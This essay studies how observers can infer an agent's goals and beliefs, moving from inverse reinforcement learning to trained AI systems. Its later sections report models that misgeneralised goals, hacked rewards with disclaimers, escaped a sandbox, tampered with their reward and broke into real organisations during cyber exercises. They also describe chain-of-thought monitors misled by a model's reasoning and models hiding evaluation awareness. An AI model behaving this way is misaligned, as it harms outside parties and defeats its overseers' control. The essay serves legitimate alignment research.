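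1. Running the planner on the reward produces the policy. A program for the policy therefore needs to be only slightly longer than a program for the simplest pair that fits.
2. The three pairs in the middle of the table need only a few lines of code on top of the policy.
3. So these three pairs are always close to the simplest that fit.

This shows that the absurd pairs are simple, but the argument also requires the sensible pair to be more complex. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture this but do not prove it. They argue that a sensible pair has to specify the size of every bias, such as why irrelevant numbers affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. They add that judgements of what is rational vary between cultures, and that centuries of effort have produced no simple rule for extracting people's goals from their behaviour.

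These points establish that the sensible pair is complex, but that is not quite enough to show that simplicity is useless for finding it. Human behaviour is complex too, and the shortest program that produces it may well contain goals and an imperfect way of pursuing them. Physicists could similarly describe the universe by a list of everything that ever happens, together with laws that do nothing, but few people think that this makes simplicity useless in physics.

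The last row of the table is harder to dismiss. It is the sensible pair with the sign of the reward reversed and the planner changed to do the opposite of what it did before. The two reversals cancel, so the behaviour is the same, and they add only a few instructions to the program. Which of the two programs is shorter can depend on the programming language. An observer who prefers simpler explanations therefore has little reason to favour the shopper's true wants over their opposite.

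### What could separate them

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that observers need normative assumptions, which are assumptions about what people want or what counts as rational that observation alone cannot supply. People make them all the time. If the shopper swears on finding the dog loose, a bystander infers that something has gone against the shopper's wishes. But swearing is also behaviour, and each pair in the table could account for it, so the bystander has assumed that swearing expresses disappointment. People's judgements of one another often agree, which suggests that they share many such assumptions.

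Looking inside the agent provides another kind of evidence. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a poker game in which Alice holds a full house and can call or fold. Bob can beat her only with two particular cards, but he is playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win money, in which case her decision program calculates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. Or she may want Bob to win, in order to flatter him, in which case the program estimates her chance from his behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Her action is the same in both cases. Anyone who could read the program would know what she wanted, provided its variables mean what their names suggest, but nobody has labelled the variables in a human brain.

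Researchers can also model how people fall short of perfect rationality. Steinhardt and Evans simulate someone who has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. A fully rational person would do it on the first day or never. After six days, an observer who assumes rationality apart from random noise is very confident that this person does not care about the task. A second observer, who also allows for hyperbolic discounting, never becomes confident of that, because giving too much weight to the present leads people to postpone things they care about.

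Inverse decision modelling generalises this approach. It infers the agent's decision procedure and includes imitation and reward inference as special cases. One version, inverse bounded rational control, describes an agent partly by how complex its decisions are and how subjective its beliefs are.

Such models improve on perfect rationality, but they do not remove the need for normative assumptions. In a common model of limited effort, a person starts from a habit and pays a price for departing from it. The odds of taking the canal path are then

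(habitual odds) × exp(difference in value / σ).

The observer of the two walking times inferred a liking for the canal worth 2.4. In this model, a habit of using the canal on just over 90 per cent of evenings would produce the same choices. If the canal path closes, a shopper who likes it loses something, while one who uses it only from habit may be better off. The formula fits both shoppers, so the observer has to decide what to count as a want.

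### Is there a single cost to find?

So far we have assumed that the shopper has a true cost, which the observer might fail to infer, but people may not have one. *Agents Over Cartesian World Models* describes people who pursue their goals in some states of mind and act out of habit in others. If the shopper compares routes when alert but takes the usual one out of habit when tired, a single cost fitted to every evening won't describe their behavior in either state.

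Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025), in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, go further and treat beliefs and goals as interpretations that an observer places on a system. They start from Roger Conant and Ross Ashby's 1970 claim that anything that regulates a system well must be a model of that system. Researchers have since built many simple machines that do their job with no apparent model. Virgo and colleagues prove a version that covers these machines too, in a setting where time moves in steps and nothing is random.

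The shopper example can illustrate the proof. Suppose the dog follows a fixed timetable. Both routes pass a gate near the shopper's home, and an open gate means the dog will be loose the next evening. An open gate makes the shopper wary, and a closed one makes them calm. A wary shopper takes the canal path, and a calm one takes the main road.

1. The observer chooses a goal, which here is that the shopper never meets the dog. Three combinations satisfy it: wary with the dog loose, wary with the dog indoors, and calm with the dog indoors.
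2. The observer looks for a regulating set, which is a group of these combinations that the system never leaves once it is in one of them.
3. The observer reads off beliefs from that set. In each state of mind, the shopper "believes" that the dog is in one of the positions that the set pairs with that state.

By the theorem, a regulating set exists exactly when an observer can interpret the agent as having beliefs that update consistently with what it senses and always imply that its goal is being met.

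But there can be several regulating sets. The smallest one here pairs a wary shopper with a loose dog and a calm shopper with an indoor dog, so a wary shopper believes the dog is loose. The observer may also include the combination of a wary shopper and an indoor dog, which is safe and leads back to the other two. In that case, a wary shopper does not know where the dog is. The shopper, the gate and the behaviour are the same in both interpretations.

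The attributed model may also be trivial. A doorstop keeps a door open and has only one internal state. The theorem attributes to it a single, unchanging belief that the door is in one of the positions where it stays open. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change with every clue. The theorem applies to both, so doing a job well is no evidence that a system has an interesting model. Richens and colleagues could extract a detailed model only because they required competence at a wide range of goals.

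According to Virgo and colleagues, the observer chooses the agent's boundary, its goal and the account of how it achieves that goal. These choices are constrained because an interpretation must fit patterns that the system really has. For instance, the gate must predict the dog. But many interpretations can fit, and Virgo and colleagues suggest that one way to compare them is to give each a numerical score.

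### Scoring a goal by its predictions

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, propose such a score. They follow the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who held that we are justified in attributing goals to a system when doing so helps to predict what it will do. Their measure, maximum-entropy goal-directedness, expresses how much it helps. For a known utility function (a reward, in the terms used so far), they calculate it in three steps:

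1. For every level of success that a policy could reach, they find the most random policy that reaches it. For a single decision, these are the softmax policies with different amounts of noise.
2. They pick the one that best predicts the system's actual behaviour.
3. The score is the average logarithm of the probability that this policy gives to the actual choices, minus the same average for random guessing.

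Suppose a mouse can go left or right, and moves towards a piece of cheese 80 per cent of the time. The softmax policy that best predicts the mouse also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time. Its average log probability is −0.50, compared with −0.69 for random guessing, and the score is the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always moves towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. Doubling the utility function doesn't change the score, because the noise adjusts to match. The score also stays the same if the utility function's sign is reversed, so a mouse that always avoids the cheese scores 0.69 too.

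When the utility function is unknown, MacDermott and colleagues calculate the score for every function in some class and take the highest score. For large classes, they represent the utility function with a neural network and adjust it step by step to improve the predictions. This search can miss the best function, so the result is a lower bound on the highest score.

They tested both versions in a small grid world where an agent tries to reach a goal beside a cliff while wind blows it off course. As they made the agent's actions more random, both scores fell. They then used an agent that always acted optimally and enlarged the goal from one square to as many as four. The score for the known utility function fell, because reaching a larger goal is weaker evidence that the agent was trying to reach it. The score for an unknown function stayed high, because the agent always headed for the nearest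 goal squares and a function that rewarded only those squares predicted its behaviour well.

The score depends heavily on which variables the researcher includes. If the utility function may depend on the actions themselves, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, for the same reason that the log-policy reward fits any behaviour. Leaving out a variable lowers the score. The shopper scores 0.11 on the observer's original map, for a goal that concerns only walking time, and 0.33 when the dog is added to the map and the utility function. MacDermott and colleagues therefore describe the score as the evidence a set of variables provides, and warn that a low score does not show that a system lacks goals. Calculating the score also requires running different policies in the environment, which an observer with only a log cannot do.

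Dennett's view would avoid many of the problems in this section. If a goal is whatever makes behaviour predictable, an observer need not search for a hidden cost function behind the behaviour and can accept an imperfect description for as long as it works, as people do with chess programs and cats.

Steinhardt and Evans urge caution with the example of a person who does a boring task for 99 days to achieve something important on day 100. An observer who believes that the person enjoys boring tasks predicts their behaviour correctly on 99 per cent of the days. A second observer, who knows the true goal but has some of the details wrong, could easily do worse. Dennett's supporters can answer that predictions should also hold in new circumstances, and MacDermott and colleagues suggest that this might distinguish true goals from spurious ones. The first observer would predict wrongly if someone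 offered the person the final result without the work, just as the assumption that the shopper loved walking led to a wrong prediction when the path grew longer.

The reversed pair in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument passes every test of this kind, since it predicts the same behaviour as the sensible pair in all circumstances. Someone who only wants to forecast how many people will use the canal path can reasonably ignore the difference. A neighbour who wants to help the shopper cannot, because the sensible pair implies shutting the dog indoors and the reversed pair implies letting it out. The neighbour has to assume that the shopper is trying to avoid the dog rather than trying and failing to find it.

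## What can be taken as known about an AI system that engineers trained?

Engineers wrote the AI system's reward, built the environments in which it trained, and keep copies of both, so it looks like a much easier case than the shopper. But having these copies doesn't necessarily make the reward and the environment known, and someone may still have to infer them from behaviour.

That conclusion holds for the heater because the software that designs an LQR solves for the one gain that minimises the cost on file. Training a neural network is less direct. The system tries many actions, and an algorithm adjusts the network's parameters to make highly rewarded actions more likely. The reward determines the adjustments, but the algorithm doesn't copy it into the network, and networks with different goals can earn the same reward.

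Suppose engineers train a model to write programs:

| Objective | In this example |
|---|---|
| Written | One point for each program that passes its tests |
| Intended | Programs that do what the user needs |
| Pursued | Not on file |

The model might be trying to write working programs, make tests pass, or please whoever checks its work. If the tests are thorough, pursuing any of these goals earns full marks.

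### A written reward as evidence

Engineers usually write a reward with particular situations in mind. In the main example of *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), Alice programs a robot to reach a target and expects it to meet only dirt paths and grass. Her reward favours short routes and penalises grass but leaves out lava, so a robot that maximises it will drive through lava if that is the shortest way.

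Hadfield-Menell and colleagues treat the written reward as an observation about what Alice wants. They assume that she tends to choose a reward that makes the robot behave well, by her own standards, in the training environment. Let w be the true weights on each type of terrain. Let φ̃ be the average number of squares of each type that the robot crosses in training if it follows the written weights w̃. The probability that Alice writes w̃ is then proportional to

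exp(c w·φ̃),

where c measures how good she is at choosing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for every possible w.

The training environment has no lava, so the lava entry in φ̃ is zero whatever reward Alice writes, and the lava weight drops out of the formula. Her reward therefore doesn't change the robot's estimate of that weight. Her penalty on grass is informative, because the robot could have crossed grass in training.

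Suppose the robot assigns a 10 per cent probability to lava costing 20 per square and a 90 per cent probability to it costing 1, like dirt. It can cross three squares of lava or go round on ten squares of dirt. Crossing costs 0.9 × 3 + 0.1 × 60 = 8.7 on average, and going round costs 10, so a robot that minimises the average cost still crosses the lava. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore combine the inference with risk-averse planning. A robot that plans for the worst case goes round, because crossing could cost 60. It would treat a harmless footbridge with the same caution if there had been none in its training.

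In simulated grid worlds, this combination did much better than taking the reward literally. It also helped when two sensors whose readings had always matched in training began to give different readings about which squares were targets. The robot that took the reward literally went to squares that only one sensor identified as targets, while the cautious robot chose a target that both sensors identified.

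The method has to take as known the written reward, the set of rewards the designer could have chosen and the behaviour that the written reward produces, all for a fixed training environment (*Active Inverse Reward Design*, 2018). That environment must also be the one Alice had in mind, which is the rational expectations assumption again, applied to the designer instead of the agent. If the training area had puddles that she never noticed, her reward would ignore them and the robot would drive through them, leading to the wrong inference that she doesn't mind.

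One remedy is to have designers write a separate reward for each environment, such as one for driving in clear weather and another for rain. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) treats each reward as an observation and combines them into a single reward. Designers then have to think about only one environment at a time.

Nobody can think through all the training environments of a modern language model in this way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was producing training environments for Claude, its family of models, faster than its systems could vet them. The company froze changes for about a month in April and flagged more than 10 per cent of the environments in use for problems that included exploitable rewards and broken tasks. Some runs had also accidentally trained on the model's written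 reasoning. Although the engineers had the code, they did not know everything it rewarded.

### When training produces a different goal

Inverse reward design helps a robot work out what Alice meant, but assumes that the robot will then pursue it. Experiments on goal misgeneralisation showed that a trained agent can pursue a different goal even when the written reward is right. In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun, a game that rewards the player for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved it, the agent still ran skilfully past the obstacles to the end of the level, and often ignored the coin.

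The agent's behavior was ambiguous in the same way as that of the walker, who may want coffee or may just like turning left. By moving the coin, the researchers learned which goal the agent had, but only after training.

Current models show related failures that are less clear-cut. In February 2026, Anthropic found that Claude Mythos Preview, then in training, was addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. The behaviour had spread from training tasks that did mention one. The model was also collecting a reward meant for honesty by adding many disclaimers. The written reward was at fault for the disclaimers, because it rewarded something its designers did not want, but a better honesty reward would not have stopped the notes. Anthropic discarded three days of training and changed the environments.

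The company then tested what happens without such repairs by training a model on 80 real environments where cheating could earn rewards. In simulated tests, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox (the closed-off system meant to contain it) and attacked other systems. It was also willing to tamper with its own reward function and to give advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Neither the original model nor several public Claude models behaved as badly in the same cybersecurity simulations.

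The comparison with the earlier version is good evidence that the training caused the change, but weaker evidence about what objective the model learned. Anthropic describes a strong motivation to achieve high scores, which fits the results, but a general habit of treating restrictions as obstacles would fit too. The results also depend on whether the model treated the systems under attack as real, since another language model was simulating them.

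### Real or simulated?

Engineers also build their models' test environments, but they can be wrong about those environments. In September 2026 Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during cybersecurity exercises. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left the real internet accessible.

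The models acted similarly but seemed to have different beliefs about where they were. Claude Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. An internal research model ran tests and concluded that it was inside a sealed replica of the internet. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise.

The cost an observer infers depends heavily on which belief the observer attributes to the model. Suppose a model gains 1 by solving the exercise, assigns a cost h to harming a real organisation, and assigns probability p to the target being real. It attacks if p × h is less than 1. When a researcher asked Mythos 5 for this probability partway through a replay of the incident, it answered 5 per cent. If that was its belief, the attack is compatible with any h below 20, so the model might assign a high cost to real harm. If its probability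 was really 90 per cent, h must be below about 1.1.

In July Anthropic had said that the models appeared to attack real targets because they believed them to be simulated. It has since withdrawn that explanation, writing that it should not have made "strong claims about what Claude believed based solely on what Claude said". One reason was an experiment in which fresh copies of each model judged the evidence from the incident one piece at a time:

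| Share of evidence judged to come from real systems | Mythos 5 | Research model |
|---|---|---|
| By fresh copies, out of context | 79% | 66% |
| By the model during the incident | 1% | 31% |

The research model's figures cover only the period when it was debating the question. Both models could recognise the evidence, but read it differently in the middle of a task. If a designer has a wrong value of *a*, an observer can treat that belief as a fixed input to the designer's decision. But the models' wish to finish the task may have shaped their beliefs, so an observer cannot hold either the wish or the belief constant while estimating the other.

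An observer of tennis players has only the matches they played, whereas Anthropic could return a copy of the model to any point in the log, change its input and run it again. Just before the point where Mythos 5 committed to the attack, the researchers added signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which its output mentioned that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at about 45 per cent. When the researchers added a line stating outright that the host was on the public internet, no run continued by the original route, although in 22 per cent the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

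A value of h just above 1 would explain these results, because the model would then stop only when it was nearly certain. But no fixed belief and cost fit another experiment, in which the researchers inserted a reminder of which systems were within the exercise. The model stopped 90 per cent of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 per cent of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier, although it could still read it. A single goal may be too simple an explanation for this behaviour.

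The research model's behaviour depended much more strongly on whether its reasoning described the situation as real or simulated. In the original log, it stopped when it recognised the name of a real company, but when Anthropic reran that moment many times, it stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of runs. It stopped in every run when its reasoning included a sentence asserting that the situation was real, and in none when the sentence asserted that the situation was simulated.

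The model's instructions also gave it no way to give up after its assigned target shut down, though an observer might assume they did. When the researchers added a command for ending the task without penalty, the model used it in every run within four turns of losing its target. Someone who thought the command had already been available would have inferred that the model strongly preferred attacking to stopping, much as an observer who overlooks the steps infers that a shopper with a pram dislikes the main road.

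In a simulated copy of the Mythos 5 incident, the newer models Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions about 30 per cent of the time, compared with about 80 per cent for Mythos 5. The newer models did so only after stating that the environment was simulated, which this time was true. The 30 per cent rate could therefore mean that they are still willing to do harm, or that they can tell when no harm is possible.

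This kind of behaviour can occur without a configuration error. In a separate evaluation, the UK government's AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes milder cases on real websites, including some where Claude worked around a restriction to reach data or submitted a form that it should not have. Anthropic says the impact was minimal. These actions show what the models were willing to do given what they believed about their situation, but they don't show what the models believed. A model might submit a form because it believes the website is a practice site, because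 it believes it has permission, or because it cares more about finishing the task than about having permission.

The wording of the instructions can remove some of this ambiguity. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". A model that finds a working connection learns that the old wording is false, and may then doubt other things it was told. The new wording still applies whatever the model believes about its surroundings, so ignoring it is much clearer evidence of what the model is prepared to do.

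### Inferring the reward of a language model

Some researchers have applied inverse reinforcement learning directly to language models. Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024), in *Insights from the Inverse*, used two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, and a reward that they knew:

1. They trained each model to produce less toxic text, using the score of a toxicity classifier as the reward.
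2. They paired non-toxic text, standing for the trained model's output, with toxic text, standing for the original model's.
3. They looked for a reward that scores the non-toxic text higher by a clear margin. This reward was a weighted sum of the numbers with which the original model represents a piece of text internally.

On held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic text with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

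These figures measure agreement with human labels, not with the reward that trained the model. The recovered rewards were slightly more accurate than the true one, whereas a perfect copy would have made the same mistakes and been equally accurate. The observers also knew that the training concerned toxicity and sorted the examples accordingly, so they didn't need the method to find out what the reward was about.

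As a further test, Joselowitz and colleagues used the recovered rewards to retrain the original models. For the smaller model, the probability of toxic output was 12.4 per cent before training on either reward, 6.7 per cent after training on the true reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the figures were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The agreement for the larger model is less impressive than it looks, because training on the true reward had hardly changed its behaviour.

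Their procedure also produced many different rewards that worked about equally well. Some gave toxic text a large penalty, while others mainly gave harmless text a bonus. Joselowitz and colleagues see this variety as a strength because an engineer can choose whichever reward suits the next model, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which reward describes the current model.

Bou, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Auditor*, keep the whole range of possible rewards by starting with a broad probability distribution over the reward's weights and updating it with successive batches of paired texts. If the distribution narrows, the data are reducing the ambiguity. If it widens, the batches may conflict or the form of the reward may be wrong. They also insert irrelevant keywords to test whether confidence in the inferred reward rises for bad reasons. Training on the inferred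 reward reduced toxicity about as much as training on the true one.

The distribution is a clear improvement on a single answer, but it covers only the weights on features that the observer supplied. Bou and colleagues also fix the comparison model and treat each reply as a single decision with no later consequences. If the true objective depends on something outside the feature list, the distribution can narrow around a wrong answer, just as the observer of the shopper grew confident that the shopper liked the canal.

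The mathematics of this kind of training shows how much an observer could recover in the best case. Bou and colleagues trained their model to maximise the reward minus a penalty, of strength η, for moving away from the original model. If training finds the exact maximum, the probability of a reply o to a prompt p is

π(o | p) ∝ π₀(o | p) exp(R(o)/η),

where π₀ is the original model and π the trained one. Rearranging gives

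R(o) = η log [π(o | p) / π₀(o | p)] + a constant for each prompt.

Suppose the original model gave each of two replies a probability of 20 per cent, and the trained model gives the first 40 per cent and the second 10 per cent. The first reply's reward is then higher than the second's by η log 4, or about 1.4η. An observer with both models could calculate this difference for any pair of replies without using inverse reinforcement learning.

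But the formula also returns a reward when training went wrong. If the model picked up a habit of writing notes to an imaginary reviewer, the formula gives those notes a high reward. This reward is the log-policy reward from earlier, measured relative to the original model. It describes how training changed the model's replies, and is evidence about the written reward only if training reached the maximum of its objective.

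Short replies almost completely avoid the problem of an unknown environment. Each word a model writes is added to the text, so the observer knows the transitions exactly, and the reward in these studies depends only on the finished reply. During its incident, Mythos 5 took more than 1,800 actions whose consequences depended on systems it could only partly observe. Success with toxicity is therefore little evidence that the same methods could separate goals from beliefs in a log of such actions.

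### Evidence from inside the system

The poker player in Armstrong and Mindermann's example could call a bet for two opposite reasons, and only someone who read the player's decision program could tell which. Engineers can read every number inside an AI system, but, as with a brain, the parts aren't labeled with what they represent.

The easiest evidence to read is the chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. It often helps, but it is also the model's own output and can mislead. Anthropic tested automated monitors that read this reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's arguments led them to conclude that the environment was simulated.

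The chain of thought may also be getting less complete. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026), who works on interpretability at Anthropic, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI has found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's. Lindsey adds that investigations of unwanted behaviour often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

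*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to turn a language model's internal activity into text using two copies of the model. The first copy receives an activation, which is a list of numbers from inside the model, and writes a description of it. The second receives only the description and tries to rebuild the numbers. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation is close to the original.

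A description with no information would not help the second copy, so training encourages informative descriptions, though it does not directly encourage true ones. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the descriptions became more informative during training. In an audit of Claude Opus 4.6, they used the method to identify cases where the model believed it was being evaluated but did not say so, and they supported these findings with independent methods.

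Anthropic used the same tool on Mythos 5. The model explicitly described its environment as simulated in 234 of its actions. In 44 of these (19 per cent), the tool's description of the model's internal activity indicated that the environment was real. A second tool found internal signals for words such as "probably" and "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions where the model was calling its environment simulated, and at 8.2 per cent of positions in comparable text.

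Both results suggest that the model was less sure than it sounded, but Anthropic treats them as weak evidence. The tool can produce false descriptions, and even an accurate one may show only that the model had registered a sign of the real internet, not that it had drawn the conclusion. Some descriptions of the model's answers to later questions mentioned "building a justification for continuing", but the phrase may describe only the text, since the model was writing an argument for continuing at the time.

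Lindsey argues that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect models' internal activity directly, because written reasoning may reveal less as models improve.

Engineers can also change a model's internal activity and observe the effect on its behaviour. The motivating example in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* is work by Lindsey's team, who steered Claude Sonnet 4.5 away from awareness that it was being evaluated. If a model behaves well in a test only because it has recognised the test, suppressing that recognition should make its behaviour worse. This supports a stronger inference than a log does, because the engineers change the belief themselves and leave the rest of the situation alone. They still have to show that they changed only that belief, since the same intervention might also make the model more careless or less able to follow instructions.
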